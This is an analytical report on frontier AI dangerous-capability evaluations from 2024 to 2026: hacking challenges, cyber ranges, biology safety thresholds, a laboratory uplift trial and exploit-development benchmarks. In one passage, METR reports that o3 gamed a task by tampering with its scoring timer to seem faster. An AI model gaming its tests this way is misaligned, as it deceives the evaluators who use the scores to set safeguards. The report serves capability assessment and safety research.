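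The single-try figures also confirm that repeated attempts were far from independent. If each attempt had an independent 29.6% chance of success, twelve attempts would solve about 99% of the professional challenges, but deep research with browsing solved only 70% in twelve attempts.

Even after these corrections, most of the rise from o1 to o3 looks real. It is less clear whether it was a break from earlier progress. On the logistic curve that links ability to scores, the rise from o1's 13% to o3's 59% is about 2.3 logits, while the rise from GPT-4o's 1% to o1's 13% is about 2.7, despite being only 12 points. The 2.7 figure is very rough, because GPT-4o's score rests on only one or two solved challenges and a less generous test. Still, this suggests that hacking ability was already rising quickly in 2024, but that the scores barely showed it because nearly all of OpenAI's harder challenges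 were still too difficult.

### What other tests found

CTFs leave out much of what makes a real attack difficult. The player knows that a flaw exists and gets a hint about where to start. A real intruder has to find the useful flaws among irrelevant details, chain several together and avoid detection.

Pattern Labs, a security company now called Irregular, tested o3 and o4-mini before their release. It writes many of its own challenges and keeps them private, so leaked solutions are much less of a concern. The tests covered finding and exploiting flaws, moving through a simulated network and avoiding detection.

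| Difficulty | o3 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 16 of 19 | 14 of 19 |
| Medium | 7 of 13 | 9 of 13 |
| Hard | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

o3 solved several challenges that o3-mini had failed, so this test also found an improvement. But o3 and o4-mini each solved 23 of the 36 challenges, while on OpenAI's professional CTFs o3 led by 59% to 41%. A lead of 18 points on one hacking test disappeared on another.

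Pattern Labs concluded that o3 would give a moderately skilled attacker only limited help. In its own account, Irregular describes a model that had some good ideas but followed through on them poorly. When o3 and o4-mini had a target's source code, they sometimes compiled it to build a practice copy of the system. At other times, they found key information for getting further in but did not use it.

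The score of zero on hard challenges is weaker evidence than it looks because there were only four of them. A model with a 20% chance of solving each one would fail all four about 41% of the time.

OpenAI's new cyber range gave a clearer negative result. The harder of its two scenarios imitated the network of a small online shop. The model began with control of one machine and had to find administrator credentials on an unprotected server, log in to the shop's website, use a known flaw to run its own commands there, and copy sensitive data out of cloud storage. OpenAI ran the scenario 30 times with only the goal, 30 times with a rough plan, and 30 times with partial code for the solution.

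No model completed the harder scenario when given only the goal or when given the plan. o3 and o4-mini succeeded fairly often when they had the code, while older models did not always read the code properly. No model completed the easier scenario, which involved only two machines, either unaided or with hints.

The range also recorded how far each model got. Without help, models made little progress through the shop's network. With the plan, o3 and o4-mini got much further, but got stuck when they had to run their own commands on the web server. A pass-or-fail score would show no difference between GPT-4o and o3 in the first two conditions, even though o3 was clearly closer to finishing.

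In April 2025, o3 could solve more than half of OpenAI's professional-level capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges but could not link simpler steps into a complete attack on its cyber range. OpenAI cited both results to justify rating o3 below High. The cyber range failure was the stronger reason, because the professional CTF score had more than quadrupled in under five months and was unlikely to stay at that level.

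METR's results suggest a smaller step in general ability to work alone. METR put o3's time horizon at about 1 hour 30 minutes, above what it had projected from earlier models, and o4-mini's at 1 hour 15 minutes. *METR's preliminary evaluation of o3 and o4-mini* compares o3 with Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out less than two months earlier and had a horizon of 54 minutes.

An increase from 54 minutes to 90 is about three-quarters of a doubling. At the long-term rate of one doubling every seven months, this would take about five months, so o3 arrived at least three months early. But the rate over the previous year had been closer to one doubling every three and a half months, and by that standard o3 was only a few weeks early. METR had updated its tasks, so its o3 figure is not strictly comparable with its earlier figures.

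On RE-Bench, another METR test, which measures AI research skills, o3 did worse than other models. According to the discussion in *Why does METR score o3 as effective for such a long time*, this result is weak evidence because it covered only five tasks, while the time horizon used almost 200.

Some of o3's apparent successes were cheating. METR caught it trying to cheat in about 1% of all attempts, and in 5 of 24 runs of a task to speed up a calculation. In that task it tampered with the scoring, for instance by changing the timer so that its program appeared to finish implausibly fast. METR counted successful cheating as failure, so these cases did not lengthen the time horizon.

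### o3-mini, strong and weak at once

o3-mini became the first OpenAI model to reach medium risk for autonomy, which covers skills such as software engineering and AI research. Its cyber rating was low, the same as GPT-4o's. OpenAI's overall rating of medium conveyed none of this difference.

The autonomy rating rested mainly on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems that a model has to fix without seeing the tests that will judge its solution. o3-mini solved 61% with a set of tools that OpenAI had built for editing and debugging files. With the standard setup it solved only 39%, against 48% for o1. So whether o3-mini was better or worse than o1 at programming depended on the tools around it. (The 61% also came from a slightly different version of the model from the one OpenAI released.)

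Its results in AI research were much weaker. Besides the 0% on OpenAI's own code changes, o3-mini trailed o1-preview by more than ten points on a set of machine-learning competitions when each had ten attempts. OpenAI therefore judged that the model could do well-specified coding tasks but lacked the open-ended research ability required for a high rating.

Results in biology were just as uneven. OpenAI asked 46 biology experts to compare answers to long questions about the laboratory work involved in creating a biological threat. For each question, an expert saw one answer from a model and one from a human specialist, and judged which was more accurate, which was easier to understand and which was easier to carry out. The human answers were taken from the three best written by specialists with internet access for an earlier test. A version of o3-mini without safety training beat both o1 and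 the human answers on all three criteria.

Yet o3-mini scored 53% on the multiple-choice virology test, six points below o1. It also did about 10% worse than o1 on expert questions about radiological and nuclear threats. Its smaller size may explain some of this. OpenAI notes in the card for o3 and o4-mini that smaller models know fewer facts about the world, and a multiple-choice question can depend on a single obscure fact. A long answer gives a model more room to reason and explain.

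For a developer setting safeguards, the expert comparison is more worrying than the quiz result, because someone seeking help would ask for an explanation. But the experts judged text, and nobody tried to follow the instructions in a laboratory. A small model's strength in one domain also doesn't predict its strength in others. o3-mini's biology answers gave no indication that it would solve only 21% of professional CTFs, or that the larger o3 would soon solve more than twice as many.

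### From 27% to 76% on a different test

Later in 2025 OpenAI reported another steep rise in hacking scores. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025), posted on December 10, gives CTF scores of 27% for GPT-5 in August and 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a model for long programming tasks, in November. The company said it was planning as though each new model could reach its high threshold. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that OpenAI linked the gains to models working longer on their own, which makes brute-force attacks more practical.

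These two scores are not comparable with those in the earlier table because OpenAI rebuilt its challenge set in July 2025. The new set had more recent competitions, a different balance of challenge types and no tasks that OpenAI considered trivial. Newer challenges are also less likely to appear in a model's training text. Combining the scores would wrongly suggest that professional-level hacking fell from 59% for o3 in April to 27% for GPT-5 in August. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) then dropped the high-school and collegiate levels and reported only professional challenges. The old and new series could be linked only through models that took both tests.

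Within the new series, scores rose 49 points in three months, about as steeply as they did from o1 to o3. Much of the rise came from a new way of handling long tasks, which OpenAI calls compaction. It trained GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to condense its work when its context window fills up and continue in a fresh one. For the CTFs, OpenAI let the model use up to ten windows. Many hacking challenges involve trying one approach after another and reading long outputs, so a model that can work beyond a single window has a large advantage.

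Outside testers who used compaction less found little or no improvement. Irregular's version of the test had 18 easy challenges, 17 medium and 6 hard. GPT-5 had solved 17, 11 and 1 of them, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max solved 17, 9 and 0. METR estimated the new model's time horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes, up from 2 hours 15 minutes for GPT-5, in line with the existing trend. METR had access to compaction but did not find that it helped much in the time available.

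Other results from Irregular do support a jump during 2025, though after o3. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* tracks the average score of the best available models on a private set of short, expert-written challenges. On the hardest challenges, the average stayed near zero until the middle of the year and reached roughly 60% by late autumn. Irregular attributes the increase partly to better models and partly to better tools around them. Because the two changed together, the chart doesn't show how much each contributed.

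That is hard to reconcile with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max solving none of the six hard challenges in Irregular's own test that November. The tasks differed, and the 60% is an average across several companies' models. But the gap is most likely due to elicitation, because Irregular had little time to experiment with compaction before the model's release.

Results from OpenAI's cyber range support the same conclusion. GPT-5 failed both of the scenarios that o3 had failed in April. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max completed both, including the attack on the online shop, without the partial solution that o3 had needed.

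## Biology thresholds crossed as a precaution in 2025

In early 2025, OpenAI's models multiplied their scores on hacking tests but stayed below the company's high threshold for cybersecurity. Biology ratings rose that year on much smaller changes in scores. On February 25, OpenAI warned that its models were "on the cusp" of helping novices create known biological threats and said it expected them to cross that line "in the near future". By August 1, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had each released a model with the extra safeguards they reserve for roughly that ability, although none of them had established that its model had it.

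### What each developer decided

In Anthropic's safety framework, AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards are for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. All earlier Claude models had run under ASL-2. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 on May 22 because, according to the system card, it "could not conclusively rule out ASL-3 capabilities". Anthropic said in its announcement that it had "not yet determined" whether the model needed this protection, and that it might remove or adjust the safeguards if it did not. The smaller Claude Sonnet 4 stayed at ASL-2.

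OpenAI followed on July 17 with ChatGPT agent, a model related to o3 that can search the web, operate a browser and run programs. According to its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), OpenAI decided to "treat this launch as High capability" in biology and chemistry. The high threshold requires that a model could meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm, and OpenAI wrote that it did not have "definitive evidence" that ChatGPT agent could.

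Google DeepMind sets an alert threshold below each critical capability level as a safety buffer. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a model that explores several lines of reasoning in parallel, came out on August 1 and reached the alert threshold for significantly helping a poorly resourced attacker towards a mass-casualty event. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) gives the result for the critical level as "More evaluation needed". The company added safeguards because it could not rule out that the model had reached that level.

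### Crossing a threshold and failing to rule it out

These decisions were precautions, though they are easy to misread as measurements. Anthropic's system card describes two kinds of test. Any dangerous model should pass a rule-out test, so a model that fails one is below the threshold. A rule-in test is meant to show that a model has crossed the threshold. It has a much higher bar and usually requires a trial with human participants. Most of Anthropic's tests were rule-out tests.

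A model that passes the rule-out tests but has not met a rule-in bar could be on either side of the threshold. Under Anthropic's policy, the stronger safeguards apply unless the company has determined that a model is sufficiently far below the threshold, so they apply in this case too.

The date of such a decision is therefore when a developer could no longer use its tests to show that its models were below the threshold. This can happen after a large jump in ability, or after a small one if the previous model had nearly reached the top of the tests. Only the scores show how large the jump was.

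### How far Claude Opus 4 moved

Anthropic had the most direct evidence, from a controlled trial in which people drafted a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Groups of eight to ten had up to two days. One group had only the internet, and others also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The internet-only group averaged 25%, the Claude Sonnet 4 group 42%, and the Claude Opus 4 group 63%, or 2.53 times the internet-only score. The ratio for Opus 4's predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, was 1.53 in an earlier round.

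In Anthropic's analysis, a multiple of 2.8 or less meant acceptable risk, and 5 or more meant significant additional risk. Claude Opus 4 was within the acceptable range, but Anthropic judged the result too close to the limit to rely on, which seems right for groups this small. If the internet-only group had averaged 22.5% instead of 25%, the multiple would have been 2.8.

The upper bar has a stranger problem. With the internet-only group at 25%, perfect plans from everyone using Claude would have given a multiple of only 4. The trial could fail to clear a model, but it had no way of reaching the fivefold bar. (Anthropic's alternative bar, a raw uplift of 0.8, was also out of reach if it means the difference between the two averages.)

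Other tests gave mixed results. Where the table lists two bars, a score below the first is evidence that the model has not reached the threshold, and a score above the second is evidence that it has.

| Test | Sonnet 3.7 | Sonnet 4 | Opus 4 | Anthropic's bars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acquisition planning trial | 1.53× | 1.70× | 2.53× | 2.8× and 5× |
| Long virology task 1, best of five | – | 0.55 | 0.83 | 0.50 and 0.80 |
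| Long virology task 2, pass@5 | – | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.50 and 0.80 |
| Weapons questions answered better than experts | 18 of 33 | 17 of 33 | 17 of 33 | 27 of 33 |
| Creative biology questions | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.45 | None |

Claude Opus 4 improved on long tasks with many steps and passed the upper threshold on one of them. It did no better than the previous model on the weapons questions, although Anthropic considers the human grading of that test unreliable. Biosecurity specialists from Deloitte questioned the model for three days and reported substantially higher risk in some parts of the process. They also found that the model made critical errors that would have stopped many attackers. Everyone in the planning trial also made critical mistakes.

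Of the three models, Claude Opus 4 is the one with the strongest evidence of a real increase in dangerous ability. The size of the increase is hard to estimate because the planning trial was small and Anthropic withholds some of its results as too sensitive to publish.

### Why beating virologists did not settle the matter

The most quoted biology result of 2025 comes from SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which covers practical laboratory problems, many of them with images. In the harder format, each question comes with several statements, and an answer is correct only if it selects every true statement and no false ones. With four statements, random guessing would succeed one time in sixteen.

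Expert virologists averaged about 22%, with 15 to 30 minutes per question and access to any resource except AI models and colleagues. o3 scored 44%, according to *Biological weapons development*, from the third-party tracker TakeOverBench. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) notes that the leading reasoning model outperformed 94% of the virologists, even on questions within their own specialities.

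This result cannot explain the decisions, because earlier models had outscored the experts. Claude Sonnet 3.7 beat the expert average, but Anthropic kept it at ASL-2. OpenAI released o3 in April with a rating below high. Anthropic called the VCT saturated, meaning that it could no longer use the test to clear any of its new models. The test still distinguishes between models, since even Claude Opus 4.5 scored only 48% in November 2025.

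A high score also does not show how much a model could help an attacker. SecureBio kept explicitly hazardous material out of the questions, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the VCT as a measure of risk-relevant knowledge, not of the ability to carry out misuse from start to finish. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?* concludes that such tests in general are not strong evidence that amateurs could succeed, mainly because they reveal so little either way, though they do leave the risk plausible.

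### OpenAI's change of rating without a jump

On OpenAI's own biology tests, ChatGPT agent performed much like earlier models. It scored no higher than they had on SecureBio's virology troubleshooting questions. On long-form questions about biological threats, it scored above 20% in all five categories, as a version of deep research had in February. It still scored below the expert consensus on tacit knowledge.

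ChatGPT agent set a record on the open-ended protocol questions but still scored below the median expert's 42%. In April, OpenAI had published a score of 43% for o3 with web access, just above the median expert, but it later lowered that figure after finding more cases in which leaked answers could have helped.

SecureBio tested ChatGPT agent separately and found it roughly level with o3, except on tasks that involve gathering and combining many sources. On ten questions that depend on finding obscure publications, ChatGPT agent got four right and o3 averaged 1.5. SecureBio had picked these questions because o3 usually gets them wrong, so the gap overstates the general difference between the models. ChatGPT agent also failed on 15 hard VCT questions that o3 usually failed.

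Seven outside specialists spent three to five hours each with a version that did not refuse requests. They rated its knowledge close to an expert's, but it was weaker at carrying out tasks with software. They thought it would most help graduate students with laboratory experience. A beginner would still need practical skills and judgement, and the model's errors could set even a semi-experienced person back by months.

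OpenAI explained that its earlier models had already been close to the threshold and that small steps add up, even if "each recent increase in capability may appear minor" when considered alone. If a developer compares each model only with the last one, its models can pass a threshold without the developer ever seeing a large change.

The scores support that account and suggest that most of the change in rating between April and July came from caution. The new ability to find and combine sources was real, and SecureBio thought it would be useful to an attacker. But OpenAI might well have rated o3 high too if it had applied July's standard in April. Fortune (2025) quotes one defender of the decision, who said a release without comprehensive safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible", even though nobody could be certain that the model was dangerous.

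### Deep Think and the judgement of experts

An unusually large step in general ability led Google DeepMind to run its full set of evaluations on Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, which it said showed "exceptional differences" from Gemini 2.5 Pro. Deep Think scored 34.8% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, up from 21.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The company published much less about how much the model had improved in dangerous biology. Deep Think beat earlier Gemini models on every multiple-choice test of biology and chemistry. On open-ended questions, its answers were often more detailed and sometimes more accurate, but they did not reliably help a user overcome all the main obstacles.

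Fifteen experts, eight from inside the company and seven from outside, then worked through specific attack scenarios. They estimated how much the model would raise an attacker's chance of success and how much time it would save. They disagreed about how likely an attack was to succeed without AI, but judged that the model gave substantially more help than web searches with some stages. Google DeepMind cites this exercise and the model's general ability as the main reasons for its decision. Independent testers were more restrained in their interim results, reporting some increase in capability but limitations similar to those of earlier models.

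Expert estimates can take in things that a quiz misses, but they are hard for an outsider to check, and these came with no published numbers. Controlled trials were rare at the time. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), a comparison of seven developers, credits only Anthropic with one. (OpenAI's 2024 trial with GPT-4 is not on the list.)

### Twenty weeks of warning

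OpenAI's February warning came 142 days before its own decision. But if o3 was already about as capable as ChatGPT agent in most of biology, the relevant ability reached the public on April 16, only 50 days after the warning.

ChatGPT agent belongs to the o3 family, as does the deep research model that prompted the warning. OpenAI therefore went from a warning to a high rating within essentially one model generation, by giving the model more tools.

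Anthropic had a similar interval of about three months. When it released Claude Sonnet 3.7 in late February, it said that a model in the near future might need ASL-3, and its next release did. Anthropic used the time to prepare more than 100 security controls against theft of the model, as well as classifiers, which are separate filters that check requests and answers for weapons-related content. In a post for METR (2026), Luca Righetti estimates that such classifiers probably took teams of engineers months to develop. A company that had waited for proof that they were needed before starting work would not have had them ready.

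### What happened in a real laboratory

The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, run in the same summer as these decisions, is the strongest evidence against a high estimate of what the models could do. The novices attended up to 39 four-hour sessions between June 26 and August 22, 2025. Half came from biological sciences and about a third from other technical fields, so many resembled the people ASL-3 is meant to cover. The trial randomly assigned them to use the internet alone or with AI models, and the staff who assessed the results did not know which group a sample came from.

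The AI group could use Claude Opus 4 and o3, without safety classifiers, from the first day, and GPT-5 was added partway through. Only nine people completed the core set of tasks, four with AI models and five without. Biology experts and skilled forecasters had predicted success rates of 27% with AI and 12% without. Both groups did much worse, and the AI group did not show the predicted advantage.

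If mid-2025 models had given novices the large, reliable boost that many feared, this trial should have shown some sign of it in completed work. The result makes it less likely that Claude Opus 4 had actually crossed the threshold. The evidence on ChatGPT agent and Deep Think is weaker, because neither is on the list of models that participants used and the trial did not measure each model's effect separately.

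But the lack of a significant difference doesn't rule out a large effect. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models may have made novices considerably worse at the work or more than twice as likely to finish it.

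The AI group did better on some partial measures. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of participants succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it, a difference just short of statistical significance. Among those who attended nearly every session, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, a significant difference. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. In an analysis added afterwards, the researchers pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

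That upper limit is close to Anthropic's bar of 2.8, but the numbers are not comparable because Anthropic measured the quality of written plans, while Hong and colleagues counted people who completed physical tasks.

How well participants used the models also affected the outcome. Two-fifths of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photo of a failed experiment might have been the best way to get advice. Participants who used the models more did no better at cell culture. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, which suggests that watching someone do the work taught them things that text did not.

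The trial differed from a real attack in several ways. The organisers supplied the laboratory and materials, and participants did the tasks separately rather than as parts of one project. Nobody with substantial laboratory experience took part, though OpenAI's specialists had expected such people to benefit most. A determined attacker might also persist for longer than the trial's eight weeks.

### Why written tests gave a different answer

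Zhang and colleagues ran a trial with models from the same period, but kept all the work on a computer. Ten people from non-scientific fields alternated between using AI and using only the internet on written questions, and 47 people with technical backgrounds did the programming tasks. Overall accuracy rose from about 5% without AI to over 17% with it. On the VCT, novices with AI scored 27.7%, compared with 5.1% without it and 22.2% for experts. (The novices had ample time, so the comparison with experts may flatter them.)

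These results fit with those of Hong and colleagues if the models helped mainly by providing information. Zhang and colleagues found one exception that is consistent with this explanation. On a long virology task, both groups received the central research paper at the start, and the AI group did no better than the other. The researchers suspect that this removed the step where a model would have helped most. The task is weak evidence on its own, because an instruction was also missing and the models refused some requests.

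Even strong written results in a narrow skill did not reliably transfer to laboratory work. Claude Opus 4 matched or beat the human baseline on a multiple-choice cloning test, but AI gave the laboratory participants no advantage in choosing cloning materials.

### Whether the caution was justified

The laboratory results came out in February 2026, nine months after Anthropic's decision. According to Righetti, the trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. Developers usually have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, so none could have waited for this evidence before each release. Four new frontier models came out while the participants were still at work.

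The companies were right to add safeguards, given what they knew in mid-2025. Written tests could no longer show that their models were safe, and the possible harm far outweighed the drawbacks of a filter that could be relaxed later. Such filters do sometimes block legitimate scientific questions. Precautionary ratings also become less informative once tests can no longer show that any leading model is safe, because every new model then gets the same rating regardless of how much it has improved. OpenAI gave the thinking version of GPT-5 the high biology rating in August 2025 and was still applying that rating to GPT-5.6 a year later.

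Hong and colleagues note that later models are stronger than those used in their laboratory trial, and they warn against treating its result as a worst-case estimate. Users are also getting better at working with AI, and developers have built specialised biology tools on top of the general models. The trial therefore provides little evidence about what a novice could do with the best models of late 2026.

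But higher test scores alone do not show that the answer has changed, since the 2025 models also had impressive scores. Righetti proposes a new laboratory trial about every six months. Now that researchers know how rarely novices succeed without AI, a gain of 15 percentage points in a later trial would be much easier to interpret.

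## Claude Mythos Preview and the jump in exploit development, April 2026

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026. On one test of exploit development, it succeeded in 72% of trials, while Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's leading model two months earlier, had succeeded in less than 1%. Anthropic kept the new model from general release, although its main safety policy did not require that. In 2025, by contrast, biology ratings had risen on the basis of small changes in scores.

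### Finding a flaw and exploiting it

A vulnerability is a mistake in a program that an attacker could use. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) describes it as "not yet an attack". An exploit is working code that uses the mistake to make the program do something its owner never allowed, such as hand over files. Many mistakes only crash the program, and browsers and operating systems have layers of protection to keep a crash from turning into anything worse.

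*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) splits exploitation into 16 measurable abilities in five tiers. At the lowest tier, a model gets the program to run the faulty code. Next, it makes the faulty version misbehave, usually by crashing it. It then gains some control over the program's memory, first inside a walled-off area and later outside it. At the highest tier, it can run arbitrary code.

Several older benchmarks test only whether a model can crash a program, so a model that can do no more than that scores as well as one that can take control of the program. The upper tiers are hard for people too. For each of the 41 bugs that Lee and Brumley use, Google offers $10,000 to the first researcher with a working exploit, even though the flaw is already public.

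### Anthropic's own results

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview covers three hacking tests. The first, Cybench, is a public set of capture-the-flag challenges. Anthropic ran 35 of them, and Mythos Preview solved each one in all ten attempts. But Opus 4.6 had also scored 100%, according to *Section 3*, an outside summary that gives the values in the card's charts, so Cybench can't measure how much the new model improved.

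In CyberGym, a model receives a short description of a known flaw in an open-source project and must produce an input that triggers it. The benchmark doesn't test whether the model can turn the resulting crash into a working exploit. With one try at each of 1,507 tasks, Mythos Preview scored 83% and Opus 4.6 scored 67%. Epoch AI instead uses 74% for Opus 4.6, a figure from a note in a later system card, which would reduce the gain from 16 percentage points to 9.

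The Firefox test used a series of crashes that Opus 4.6 had found in the part of Firefox 147 that runs JavaScript. Mozilla fixed the underlying flaws in the next version. Anthropic gave models 50 categories of these crashes and asked them to turn one into an exploit that could copy a secret file. It ran five trials starting from each category, 250 in all.

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos Preview built a working exploit 181 times and gained partial control another 29 times. Opus 4.6 had built a working exploit only twice in several hundred earlier attempts. The gap is smaller if partial control also counts as success, with Mythos Preview succeeding in 84% of trials and Opus 4.6 in 15%.

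Anthropic ran the test without the browser's process sandbox, which limits what an attacker can do after breaking in, so a successful exploit in the test falls short of an attack on a real user's browser. Anthropic had given the same warning about Opus 4.6's two "crude" exploits. However, Carlini and colleagues report one case in which Mythos Preview got past both a browser's sandbox and the operating system's.

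They also ran each model once on each of roughly 7,000 entry points into open-source projects, and graded the worst crash it caused on five levels. Opus 4.6 reached the lowest level in 150 to 175 cases, the second in about 100 and the third once. Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes at the two lowest levels and a handful at the next two. Full control of the program, the highest level, was still rare, but Mythos Preview achieved it on ten fully patched programs and Opus 4.6 on none.

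Carlini and colleagues say Anthropic did not train the model specifically for these skills, and attribute them to general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently. If they are right, Anthropic could not have foreseen this jump from the amount of hacking in the model's training.

### Two bugs behind most of the successes

Anthropic found that almost all of the Firefox successes used the same two bugs. Each trial started from one crash category, but the model could look through the others and choose the most promising. It nearly always settled on the same two bugs, whatever its starting point.

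The 181 successes are not 181 different exploits. They show that Mythos Preview could reliably pick out the best bugs and turn them into working exploits, a skill that an attacker needs, but they are much weaker evidence of how many kinds of flaw it could exploit.

Anthropic repeated the test without crashes from those two bugs. Mythos Preview still gained at least partial control in 85% of trials, but its rate of full success fell from 72.4% to 4.4%. Across both versions of the test, it exploited four distinct bugs, while Opus 4.6 exploited only one, and did so unreliably.

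The smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6's score, including partial control, rose from 4.4% to 12% when the two best bugs were removed. After reading a few transcripts, Anthropic guessed that Sonnet had also recognised these bugs but wasted its effort on them because it could not exploit them, and that it explored the rest more thoroughly once they were gone.

The drop to 4.4% could mean that Mythos Preview's ability was narrow, or that hardly any of the remaining crashes could lead to a full exploit. Choosing between these explanations would require knowing how many of those crashes a human expert could exploit. Mythos Preview succeeded in 181 trials, compared with 2 for Opus 4.6, while the number of distinct bugs exploited rose from one to four.

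### Exploit tests on other software

Two academic benchmarks published in May tested the model on many more bugs. Lee and Brumley used 41 flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine inside Chrome, and left V8's standard protections on. Each model got the vulnerable program, the fix for the flaw, and up to 300 turns, each consisting of one round of thinking and one action.

*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that the eight public models tested could routinely reach the flaw and often cause a crash, but almost never got further than limited control inside the walled-off area. Mythos Preview ran its own code on 18 of the 41 bugs. Among the public models, only OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so, on one bug, and it needed OpenAI's own tools. Mythos Preview's total rises to 21 with a second set of runs, in which the test software sometimes prompted models to keep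 going. Anthropic ran the Claude models itself, and Cheng, Lucas and colleagues checked the transcripts.

ExploitGym covers a wider range of software. In its main comparison, Wang and colleagues turned off the standard defences and gave each model two hours per flaw. The table shows how many of the 898 flaws each model exploited.

| Model | Total | Ordinary programs | V8 | Linux kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
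| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 | 12 | 2 | 1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 38 | 15 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 71 | 27 | 22 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 157 | 107 | 38 | 12 |

Mythos Preview exploited more than ten times as many flaws as Opus 4.6, but Opus 4.6 was unusually weak at this for a leading model. Mythos Preview exploited three times as many as GPT-5.4, the best earlier model in the table. The tenfold figure therefore describes Anthropic's progress between two generations and overstates the improvement in the best available model. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 exploited more than twice as many flaws as GPT-5.4 and did better than Mythos Preview on the Linux kernel.

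To succeed, a model also had to use the flaw it was given. If taking control through another flaw counts too, Mythos Preview's total is 226 and Opus 4.6's is 36, about a sixfold difference.

Mythos Preview's lead over GPT-5.5 was modest on ExploitGym and very large on ExploitBench, and the benchmarks' different defences probably explain much of this. ExploitBench keeps V8's internal sandbox on, and only Mythos Preview could reliably escape it. On ExploitGym, with the sandbox off, Mythos Preview exploited 38 V8 flaws and GPT-5.5 exploited 27. The size of the jump therefore depends on how well protected the target is, and it was largest on the kind of software people actually use.

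### Two rounds of British tests

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two versions of the model, and much of the later argument drew on its results for the first. In April, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported a 73% success rate on expert-level capture-the-flag challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025.

AISI also tested models on The Last Ones, a cyber range where the task is a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. AISI estimates that the attack would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

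The advance looks smaller in those averages than in the first-ever completion. Opus 4.6 had already reached step 28 in its best attempt. Since every step has to succeed, a moderate gain in reliability could explain the change from near misses to complete attacks.

The early checkpoint behind these April results could not finish AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial control system. It got stuck in the office IT section of the network, so the failure reveals little about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

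In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint it had since received finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. The earlier checkpoint and GPT-5.5 each finished The Last Ones three times. The newer checkpoint's improvement from three to six could easily be luck, since a gap that large in its favour would turn up nearly one time in five if both checkpoints were equally good. Cooling Tower is better evidence of improvement because no model had completed it before. AISI noted that a later version of the same model can bring a notable jump without a new release.

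Both ranges are easier than a real company's network because they have no defenders and don't penalize the model for setting off alarms. But AISI stopped each attempt at 100 million tokens while the model was still making progress, so a better-funded attacker might get further.

AISI also estimates models' time horizons for hacking, meaning the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had revised that to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both beat the faster trend, but AISI can't measure by how much, because only six of its tasks take an expert eight hours or more and Mythos Preview solved all six every time.

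### Three weeks ahead or seven months

By early May, enough results were public for people to argue that Anthropic had exaggerated. *How good is Mythos?*, an essay in the newsletter Point Estimate, makes the most careful version of this argument. For each of several hacking tests, it fits a trend to the best earlier scores and estimates when that trend would have reached Mythos Preview's score. Pooling the tests puts the model 0.75 months ahead of the trend, or 2.6 months at the optimistic end of the estimate. GPT-5.5 is slightly further ahead, at 1.36 months.

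The essay relies most on CyberGym because it has the most data. Mythos Preview scored 83.1% on it and GPT-5.5 scored 81.8%, both close to the trend. Mythos Preview was also on trend in a Microsoft test. In AISI's first results, Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones three times and GPT-5.5 finished it twice. GPT-5.5 cost a quarter to a fifth as much per token, so it might have been the stronger attacker on an equal budget.

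Epoch AI reached a very different figure in June. It combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index, using a modified form of the method behind its general index, and drew a trend line through the leading models since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the line (90% interval of 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months).

The old trend would have produced a model this good at hacking around November 2026, with an interval from July 2026 to May 2027. That interval is far too wide for planning, but even its earliest date is later than any in the essay's range.

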